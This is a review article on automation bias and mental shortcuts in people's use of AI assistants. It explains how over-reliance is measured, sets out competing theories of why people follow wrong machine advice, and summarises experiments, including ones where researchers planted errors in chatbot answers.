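# Automation bias and mental shortcuts in how people use AI assistants

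## What automation bias is and how reliance on advice is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. For example, a driver might follow satellite navigation past a "road closed" sign. Psychologists described the bias in airline cockpits in the 1990s, and later researchers found it among doctors who use diagnostic software and people who work with AI. AI assistants, the chat programs that answer questions on almost any subject, create far more opportunities for the bias because most of their advice is good and some of it is wrong in ways that take effort to spot. People also make the reverse mistake of rejecting good advice, so a study of the bias has to measure both errors.

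Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the system did not point it out. For example, a writer makes a commission error by accepting a spell-checker's bad correction, and an omission error by overlooking a misspelt word because the spell-checker did not underline it.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a mistake made with a computer's help counts as automation bias only if the person had access to evidence against the system's output. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation prompt is biased if the flight instruments show a discrepancy, but not if there was no such evidence. Evidence counts as accessible if someone with the expertise for the role could recognise it as contradictory, unless an unreasonable workload put it beyond reach.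 They call the bias weak when people never look at the contrary evidence and strong when they look at it and follow the system anyway. Policy writing uses the term more loosely. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, applies it to over-reliance on an automated system in general.

Complacency and algorithm aversion are easy to confuse with automation bias. Complacency is monitoring a system too little, so that people detect fewer of its malfunctions than they would if they did the job by hand. It overlaps with the weak form of automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge, but complacency describes a person's attention and automation bias describes the decision that follows. Algorithm aversion is avoiding an algorithm, often after seeing it err, even though it does better than the alternative. For example, someone might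 delete a route planner after one traffic jam and then pick slower routes unaided.

Reasonable trust is harder to define. Trust is well calibrated when reliance matches what the system can do, and deferring to a system that clearly outperforms people can be rational, especially when nobody could check its output in reasonable time. One objection to the strong form of the bias is therefore that people who drop their own correct judgement may have been unsure of it and sensibly deferred to the more accurate system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with a hypothetical loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant is creditworthy, but defers to an AI score of "high risk". The officer knows that the system's data underrepresent people with irregular gig-economy incomes, such as this applicant. Low confidence does not excuse the deference, because the officer had a specific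 reason to doubt the score. The reply works for that case, but when people have no such reason, only a count over many cases can show that their trust was excessive.

### Origins in the cockpit

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the concept of automation bias with NASA's Ames Research Center, when airlines were installing cockpit computers that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier's group, recounted by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots using it, 75% complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same error.

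The classic definition of automation bias comes from *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. It defines the bias as omission and commission errors that come from using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) described simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of a fire. Virtually all of them shut the engine down, yet then stated in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

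In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the missing comparison of the same events with and without a computer. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, reported when they passed points on a map, and pressed buttons when any of four gauges went into the red. Half of them also had a monitoring aid, a simulated system that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid was right on 88, gave no prompt on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and the map were always right.

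| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.03 correct responses | 71.85 correct responses |
| 6 with no prompt | 2.44 missed (41%) | 0.18 missed (3%) |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 3.92 wrong prompts followed (65%) | does not apply |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct responses | 83.68 correct responses |

The 41% is the omission rate and the 65% is the commission rate. Both match the figures Aviation Today reported. (Skitka's discussion also gives 65% as the accuracy on the six unprompted events, but her mean of 2.44 misses implies an accuracy of 59%.) Only one student followed none of the wrong prompts, and 23.1% followed all six.

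The aid improved its users' performance overall, as the bottom row of the table shows, though people often cite the error rates without that result. Users gave about eleven more correct responses where the aid was right and about six fewer where it failed, and a less accurate aid could easily have made them worse overall. The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%, yet they still missed many of the events it missed. Because they were students doing a simplified task with nothing at stake, the percentages are a poor guide to how airline crews would perform. The gap between 41% and 3% is much harder to dismiss, because both groups faced identical events.

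### Heuristics, and the state of the evidence in 2026

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that usually gives a good enough judgement with little effort but errs in predictable ways. Accepting a computer's prompt instead of checking for oneself is one, as the 1998 definition of automation bias implies. Four others come up often in research on AI advice.

Availability is judging how likely or common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A traveller who has just watched footage of a plane crash may drive instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. Anchoring is staying too close to the first number or answer one sees. A buyer who sees a flat advertised at £400,000 tends to bid near that figure even if similar flats on the street sold for much less.

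Base-rate neglect is ignoring how common something is when judging a particular case. When people hear that a stranger is shy and loves books, many guess that he is a librarian, though there are far more shop assistants and plenty of them are shy readers. Fluency is how easily people read and understand a text, which they can mistake for a sign that it is true. A smoothly written advert can make a vitamin pill seem more effective than a clumsy one would.

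The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, identifies people's preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias. Its main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. The report also cites a study in which a chatbot that helped people write shifted both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions towards those it suggested. This is a less clear example of automation bias, because opinions have no correct answer to measure errors against.

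The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It lists proposed remedies, including teaching people how to use AI well and "reliance drills" that test whether employees rely on AI too much, and describes their usefulness as highly dependent on context. It also notes that researchers have little access to data on real use and few long-term studies.

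### Four outcomes and two ratios

Ideally, people would follow AI advice if and only if it is correct, but they often fail to do so (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). Most experimenters measure how far people fall short in two steps. The participant first answers alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

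In a task with two possible answers, the informative cases are those where a person's first answer differs from the advice. When they agree, a final answer that matches the advice doesn't show whether the advice had any influence. A disagreement can end in four ways.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct reliance on the AI |
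| Wrong | Right | Keeps own answer | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own answer | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced a ratio for each kind of disagreement:

Relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice ÷ all cases of own wrong answer and correct advice

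Relative self-reliance = correct answers kept ÷ all cases of own correct answer and wrong advice

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right alone, while the AI gets 80 right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 56 questions and both are wrong on 6. Only the AI is right on 24, and only the person is right on the other 14. Suppose the person switches to the AI's correct answer on 18 of the 24 and keeps their own correct answer on 7 of the 14. Relative AI reliance is 18 ÷ 24, or 75%, and relative self-reliance is 7 ÷ 14, or 50%. The person's final score is 56 + 18 + 7 = 81.

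A second person, who copies the AI every time, scores 80, with a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of zero. The two people's overall accuracy differs by only one point, although the second never caught an error. A person who always recognised which side was right would have scored 94. Accuracy is still the measure that Raees and Papangelis found most often, in 16 of their 22 studies.

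Zero self-reliance can be reasonable. When the participant and the AI disagree in this example, the AI is right in 24 of 38 cases, or 63%. Someone who can't tell its good advice from its bad does best to copy it every time, and would score only 75 by tossing a coin over each disagreement. This is why the definition needs the condition about contrary evidence. Zero self-reliance points to bias if the participant had the means to catch the errors, but otherwise it may only reflect a sensible policy.

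The two ratios also need to be read together. A person who switches in 60% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, scores 60% on relative AI reliance and 40% on relative self-reliance. Anyone who switches indiscriminately gets two figures that add up to 100%, so only a higher sum shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. The person in the worked example has a sum of 125%. An intervention that only makes people more willing to switch will raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

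*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a similar pattern. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance by 0.3 to 32.9% compared with explanations based on the features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0 to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Because the ranges are very wide, we can be more confident in the directions of these effects than in their sizes.

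A single combined score can hide how people handle wrong advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experimenters warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

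### Weight of advice, and what the figures depend on

For numerical estimates, researchers can use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 40%, sees a forecast of 80% and settles on 50%. They have moved 10 of a possible 40 points, so the weight they gave the advice is 10 divided by 40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the calculation would then divide by zero.

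Weight of advice also works for the 100 yes-or-no questions, with "no" coded as 0 and "yes" as 1. Each disagreement then gets a weight of 1 if the person switches to the advised answer and 0 if they keep their own. The person in the example switched in 25 of 38 disagreements, 18 times to right advice and 7 times to wrong advice, so the average weight is 0.66. This average measures only how much the advice influenced the person. It would be just as high if most of the switches had been to wrong answers, so a high weight of advice isn't evidence of automation bias unless we also know how good the advice was.

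The effect of the same behaviour on the final score also depends on how often the advice is wrong. If the person's two ratios stay at 75% and 50% but the AI is right only half the time, the expected final score drops from 81 to about 64, below the 70 that the person gets alone. Even if participants behave identically, assistance can therefore lower scores in an experiment that plants errors in half the advice and raise them in one that plants errors in a tenth.

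The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on how it is defined. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take what they call the traditional view, which counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand. In the original example, the AI was wrong 20 times and the person ended up with its wrong answer 13 times, a rate of 65%. A stricter definition counts only the times the person gave up a correct answer for wrong advice, which gives a rate of 7 out of 14, or 50%.

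None of these measures captures omission errors well, because people can't switch to advice the system never gave. Detecting these errors requires a comparison group that works without the system, as in the 1999 flight simulator study. The two-step procedure also doesn't match how many people use AI assistants. It makes people commit to an answer before they see the advice, but many users ask the assistant first and never form their own answer.

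## Theories of why people follow wrong machine advice

People who accept an AI system's wrong answer may not have looked for evidence against it, may have looked at that evidence without taking it in, or may have taken it in but trusted the machine more. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which differ in what should make these errors more common.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
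|---|---|---|
| Accepting the output is a shortcut that replaces looking for information | More errors when contrary evidence is harder to reach | People follow the machine even with the contrary evidence in front of them |
| People believe that machines are objective and exact | Advice has more influence when it carries a machine's name | The label makes no difference |
| Attention goes elsewhere | More errors under heavy workload | Errors are just as common when people have one task and plenty of time |
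| Checking isn't worth the effort | More checking when errors are likelier or costlier, less when checking is harder | People check equally often whatever the stakes |
| AI acts as a third system of thought | People stop reasoning and grow more confident, even when wrong | A human adviser or a printed answer has the same effect |

More than one of these explanations can be true, even of the same person. A result can show that an explanation is incomplete without showing that it never applies.

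### The shortcut account

Mosier and Skitka start from the idea that people are "cognitive misers", who spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. Because reading a prompt takes almost no effort and the prompt is usually right, people accept it instead of comparing several gauges, which takes effort. They then make a commission error when they follow a wrong prompt, and an omission error when the system fails to flag a problem and they take its silence as a sign that all is well.

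Belief in the superiority of computers plays little part in the original version of this account. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Skitka's group reported in 2000 that such beliefs were only weakly related to commission errors. In the group's earlier work, the same beliefs had strongly predicted whether people obeyed a computer that contradicted the available information, but all the relevant data had been easy to see. The two findings are compatible because people who can see the contrary evidence follow the machine only if they give it more weight than the evidence, while people who have to search for the evidence may never consider it.

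The original shortcut can't explain why people follow the machine even when they can see the evidence, but a different one might. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Pennsylvania State University, introduced the term "machine heuristic" for the belief that machines are more objective and exact than people. For example, a customer might accept a supermarket till's total without checking it but recount the change from a market trader who did the sum in his head.

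An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), described by Jovchevski and colleagues, supports this idea. Participants saw a stranger's past choices in a trust game, predicted what the stranger would do next, and then decided whether to cooperate. Among those who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labeled as coming from an AI. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. The AI result is striking because predicting a stranger's intentions isn't an obvious task for a precise machine.

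People may also start with inflated expectations. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet's group, most participants expected an automated aid to do much better than a human aid. Even after the experimenters told participants that the automated aid had made twice as many errors as the participants had, an explanation of why it might err raised their trust in it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, describes a study in which people who credited an AI with knowledge or intelligence tended to take more of its advice, while those who credited it with emotions took slightly less. These are only correlations, but they are more consistent with people following an AI because it seems exact and unemotional than because it seems like a human companion.

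The machine heuristic can explain opposite results, which makes it hard to test. People who expect a machine to be exact may follow its advice too readily, but they may also abandon it after one mistake, because they expected none. A testable version would have to predict when each happens, for example over-reliance before the first visible error and algorithm aversion after it.

### The attention account

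Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. When a machine seems to be handling one task, people turn their attention to others. For example, a pharmacist who takes a phone call while software screens the prescriptions may glance at the screen without registering that a dose is wrong. In their model, the person's characteristics, the situation and the design of the system also contribute. The bias tends to be stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

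Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Limited attention would help explain why, since telling people to be vigilant doesn't give them more attention.

The 1999 flight simulator study fits both the attention account and the shortcut account. The students had several tasks at once, so they may have missed events because they were saving effort or looking elsewhere. A better test is to give people only one task. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in single tasks such as detecting cancer on scans and interpreting heart traces. The bias can therefore occur without divided attention, though people's minds can wander during a single task.

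Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI. In 38 of 560 assisted estimates (7%), the experts gave up a correct first estimate to follow wrong advice. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but no more frequent, which counts somewhat against the attention account. However, with only 38 such cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate increase in frequency.

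Even when people look at contrary evidence, they may fail to take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found little evidence on whether people who make commission errors discount what they have seen or never process it. The false memories in the 1998 cockpit study suggest that some never process it, because a pilot who had read the indicators and decided to ignore them should have remembered what they showed.

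### The rational account: when checking is worth it

Checking takes time and effort, so even a careful person won't check everything. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check finds the error, if there is one.
- L is the loss from acting on wrong advice.
- c is the cost of checking.

Someone who accepts the advice unchecked has an expected cost of p × L. Someone who checks always pays c, and still loses L if the advice is wrong and the check misses the error, which happens with probability p × (1 − d). Checking is therefore cheaper when

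c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides gives the rule:

Check if p × d × L > c

Suppose a traveller asks an AI assistant whether her ticket is valid on an earlier train. The assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and following a wrong answer would cost her a £100 fine. Reading the ticket conditions would catch 60% of wrong answers and take £3 worth of effort. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.6 × £100 = £3, the same as the value of the effort. Checking reduces her chance of a fine from 5% to 2% but adds £3 of effort, so her expected cost is £5 whether or not she checks.

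The break-even error rate is therefore 5%. If the true rate is lower, she does better by never checking, even though she will sometimes follow wrong advice. Her policy would be sensible, although an observer who saw only the times she followed wrong advice might call her biased.

Misjudging the error rate can make the same reasoning go wrong.

| True error rate | Rate she believes | Her choice | Her expected cost | Expected cost of the best choice |
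|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | Doesn't check | £10.00 | £7.00 |
| 2% | 10% | Checks | £3.80 | £2.00 |
| 10% | 20% | Checks | £7.00 | £7.00 |

The third misjudgement is harmless because both figures are above 5%, so she makes the right choice anyway. A misjudgement does harm only when it puts her on the wrong side of the break-even rate.

The rule also assumes that checking never leads her to reject good advice. If it did so 2% of the time, and each mistake lost £50, the break-even rate would rise to about 6.6%, so people who are bad at checking have more reason to defer.

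People can't correct a misjudged error rate unless they find out when the advice was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments, the first with 123 students. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. Depending on the group, the chatbot was always right, right half the time or always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the chatbot that was always right 67% of the time and on the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

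Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors, so they seem to have underestimated p at first. But d was probably low too. In a pretest, 90 students got only 47% of the two-option questions right, about the same as guessing. Many participants therefore had little ability to catch the chatbot's errors, so the result is better evidence of misjudged reliability than of automation bias in the strict sense.

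Underestimating the error rate can't explain the 1999 simulator results, because the students overestimated it and so should have checked too much rather than too little. A defender of the rational account could reply that nothing was at stake, which makes L close to zero, and that steering made checking harder, which raises c. Both replies are plausible, but the account can fit any behaviour if researchers choose L and c after seeing the results.

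A fairer test sets the stakes in advance by paying people for correct answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that this suppression persists even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) found that a bonus combined with feedback made people reject a chatbot's wrong answers more often, though many still accepted them. This partly supports the rational account, but because people received the bonus and feedback together, it's unclear which made the difference. The bonus was only 20 cents per question. Since about half the chatbot's answers were wrong, checking them perfectly would have earned people only about 10 cents more per question on average, and some may reasonably have thought that too little for the effort.

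### Tri-System Theory and cognitive surrender

Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A shopper uses System 1 when an offer feels like a bargain and System 2 when she works out the price per kilo. Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton business school, propose a Tri-System Theory that adds AI as System 3. They define it as automated, data-based reasoning that takes place outside the brain and responds to the user.

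The theory distinguishes several ways of using AI. In cognitive offloading, a person hands over a defined task and continues to reason. For example, the shopper might have a chatbot convert ounces to grams and then compare the prices herself. In cognitive surrender, she asks which packet is the better buy and adopts the answer as her own with little scrutiny. On the "autopilot" route, she adopts the output without thinking for herself at all. System 3 can also prompt her to think harder, for instance if its answer surprises her.

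Shaw and Nave regard surrender as broader than automation bias, which they associate with specific omission and commission errors. Surrender is a general tendency to let AI make one's judgments, so it includes cases where the AI is right. They accept that it is "not inherently irrational". They expect people who surrender to override the AI rarely, justify their answers briefly and feel more confident even when they are wrong.

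The theory's most useful addition is its prediction that people become more confident in a wrong answer. The 1998 definition of automation bias doesn't imply this, and overconfidence would make people less likely to seek a second opinion.

Surrender is much harder to separate from automation bias in the data. When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following it as surrender, which makes surrender the same as a commission error. They counted rejecting the wrong answer and then answering correctly as offloading. Neither category depends on how the person reasoned. Someone who thought hard and found the AI's explanation convincing would count as surrendering, and someone who ignored the AI's answer would count as offloading even though she delegated nothing to it. To show that people stop deliberating, researchers would need evidence of their reasoning, such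 as notes made while solving the problem.

It is also doubtful that AI deserves to be called a third system. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the researchers' view that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Seven short puzzles with an optional chatbot are a narrow basis for such a general claim. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* likens surrender to older forms of mental laziness, such as a sitcom character accepting whatever his wise neighbour tells him. If asking a neighbour has the same effect, AI is a new adviser rather than a new system of thought. Shaw and Nave compared having an AI with having no help, so their experiments can't show whether a human adviser would have the same effect.

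Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers. Their participants relied on chatbots 83% of the time and on other people 65% of the time, so it does seem to matter whether the adviser is a machine or a person. But a good record didn't increase the chatbot's influence significantly more when participants conversed with it than when they were given only its answer. The researchers suggest that people may just learn how reliable a cue is, which requires no third system.

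The main scholarly objections predate the theory and concern the two systems it builds on. Melnikoff and Bargh (2023), in *Hoist by its own petard*, argue that Systems 1 and 2 don't exist. Sherman and Klein (2023) doubt that a prominent version of the two-system approach is simple enough or falsifiable enough. They want researchers to test which features a mental process has instead of assuming that it belongs to one system or the other. If these critics are right, there is little basis for adding a third system. The idea of surrender could still hold, because people can adopt an answer without scrutiny however the mind is organised.

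### Separating bias from reasonable deference

To tell bias from reasonable deference in an experiment, researchers need to know how well participants could have done with the information they had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to estimate this. It begins with a contradiction in earlier research. When people with AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors can be cases where they accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

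The framework compares the person's score with three others:

- The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers in each case.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person, but chooses the cases ideally.

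The gap between the benchmark and the baseline is the most that combining the two sets of answers can add. Guo and colleagues express two kinds of loss as shares of that gap:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

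In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions, the person and the AI disagreed on 38. Suppose the AI's answer had a visible warning sign, such as a missing source, in 13 of those disagreements. The person was right in 9 of the 13 and the AI in 4. In the other 25, the AI was right in 20 and the person in 5. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI only in those 25 disagreements. Adding the 56 questions that both got right, the score would be 56 + 20 + 9 = 85. Copying the AI every time gives the baseline score of 80, so the gap is 5 points.

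| Decision-maker | Disagreements in which they follow the AI | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 25 | 85 | 0% | 0% |
| Person in the example | 25 | 81 | 0% | 80% |
| Person who always copies | 38 | 80 | 100% | 0% |

The person in the example relied on the AI exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker, but sometimes in the wrong cases. Learning to notice missing sources might help her, but being told to trust the AI less would not. The person who always copied would benefit from trusting it less when the warning sign appeared. Without that or any other clue, the ideal decision-maker would also copy every answer, so under this benchmark always copying is an error only when there is evidence that an answer may be wrong.

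Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal's group in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal's group suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it more often than was ideal, but this accounted for very little of the performance loss, most of which came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Blanket trust in machines, or surrender on every question, would have produced mainly loss from following the AI too often, so neither explains this result well.

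Lai and Tan ran another experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that consistently outperformed them. The ideal decision-maker scored barely higher than someone who always copied the AI, because human judgement added almost no useful information. Guo and colleagues concluded that the experiment was poorly suited to testing whether people and AI do better together. Participants could have scored higher by following the AI more often, even though they would also have accepted more of its wrong answers.

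The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because nobody can observe how often the AI is right in identical cases. The main estimates avoid this problem by letting the ideal decision-maker learn from the actual outcomes. In the worked example, that would raise the benchmark from 85 to 94, and the person would be faulted for errors they had no way to detect. Guo and colleagues report that a more cautious method, which groups similar cases, supported the same conclusions.

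The framework also assumes that thinking takes no effort. A participant who skips a check that isn't worth the effort still shows a loss, so researchers have to measure the effort of checking before they can call that loss a bias.

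## Experiments with planted errors: members of the public

The questions an AI system gets wrong in ordinary use are often hard ones that people would have got wrong anyway, so it is difficult to tell how much harm the advice did. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting errors in answers they choose, ideally at random. Questions with wrong advice are then about as hard as those with correct advice, so a difference in people's scores must come from the advice. A comparison group without AI shows how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice hurts.

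Suppose people get 60% of quiz questions right alone but only 45% when given wrong advice. On at least 15 of every 100 questions, the advice led them to give a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. Trusting the adviser may have looked sensible beforehand, but these errors are much stronger evidence of bias than cases where people followed wrong advice on questions they would have missed anyway.

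### Reasoning puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave tested their Tri-System Theory in three experiments of this kind with 1,372 people. Everyone tried seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a cup and saucer cost £11 together and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer, the saucer costs 50p, but many people think it costs £1. They could find the error in a few seconds by checking, since a £1 saucer would mean an £11 cup and a total of £12.

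A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People could consult it as much as they liked, or not at all, and typed in their own final answer.

In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Another 238 could consult the chatbot, and they got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when it was wrong. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

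These numbers are consistent with nearly everyone either solving the puzzle themselves or taking the chatbot's answer. If people who left the chatbot closed did as well as the comparison group, at 45.8%, then given the overall scores, those who opened it must have got about 92% right when it was correct and about 19% right when it was wrong. That is very close to what they would have scored by copying it as often as they did.

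Some of the people who followed the chatbot would have given the same wrong answer alone, because the planted error was the mistake that people tend to make unaided, and the comparison group got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The experimenters didn't record people's answers before they saw the chatbot's, so the 79.8% isn't strictly a rate of over-reliance. The 14-point drop in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, although it includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

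The chatbot's correct answers helped people more than its wrong answers hurt them. Across all the puzzles, people with the chatbot got about 51% right, roughly 5 points more than people without it, even though half its answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy did, from 65.3% to 77.0%. People who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

People who said they trusted AI consulted the chatbot more and followed more of its wrong answers. People who did well on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. People who enjoy effortful thinking consulted the chatbot less, but when they did, they were not clearly better at rejecting its mistakes.

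### Time pressure, bonuses and feedback

In Study 2, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and another 257 had unlimited time. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly chosen puzzle. People with the time limit consulted it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for people with unlimited time, and followed its wrong answers about as often (72.3% compared with 74.6%). Shaw and Nave had expected people with the time limit to rely on it more.

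Time pressure mainly made people worse at the puzzles. Accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot fell from 46.9% to 32.6%. Correct advice made up for this drop. Hurried people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when it was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. These people chose to use it, so they may have differed from the rest in other ways, though the experimenters found no difference in intelligence scores.

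Hurried people were also less likely to correct a wrong answer. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time. Under time pressure, they did so only 6.2% of the time.

In Study 3, 238 of 450 people received 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without the bonus and feedback rejected 20.0%. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, 92.2% against 87.6%. A general loss of trust would have led them to follow fewer correct answers too, so these people had become better at telling good advice from bad.

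It is less clear that the bonus and feedback reduced the harm from wrong advice. With them, accuracy was 45.5% instead of 30.7% on puzzles with wrong advice, but it was also 64.2% instead of 42.4% on the puzzle without the chatbot. Compared with working alone, wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 19 points with the bonus and feedback and 12 points without them. Each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot, so the larger drop could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the drop became smaller. People seem to have become better at the puzzles generally.

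Wharton Executive Education quotes Nave as saying that a good AI system helps people when it's right and doesn't harm them when it's wrong. The chatbot fell well short of that standard, even with paid participants who got immediate feedback. They scored 63.3% on puzzles with the chatbot, about the same as without it, so the help from its correct answers only made up for the harm from its wrong ones.

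Study 3 also measured people's confidence after each answer, before they learned whether they were right. Confidence averaged 82.2% with the chatbot available and 77.5% without. Having the chatbot raised confidence even on puzzles where its advice was wrong, to about the same level as when its advice was correct. Even so, people were more often right when they felt more confident.

### Questions the AI nearly always got wrong

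Shaw and Nave counted only right and wrong answers, but sometimes the best response is to admit ignorance. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro studied this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, published in July 2026. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

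The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so that a language model would tend to invent them. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In Study 1a, people could ask the live model the question, but it failed to respond to about 10% of requests. The later experiments used recordings of its answers, which people could request in Studies 1b, 2 and 3 and which appeared automatically in Study 4.

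In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Study | People in study | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no money at stake | 812 in both rows | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
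| 2, money at stake | | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 843 in both rows | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 853 in both rows | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The main result, the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers, is less surprising than it looks, because people who have just looked something up no longer think they don't know it. The same might happen with an encyclopedia that contained a misprint, but the experiments didn't include such a comparison. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know it was wrong, and many had probably never seen some of the films.

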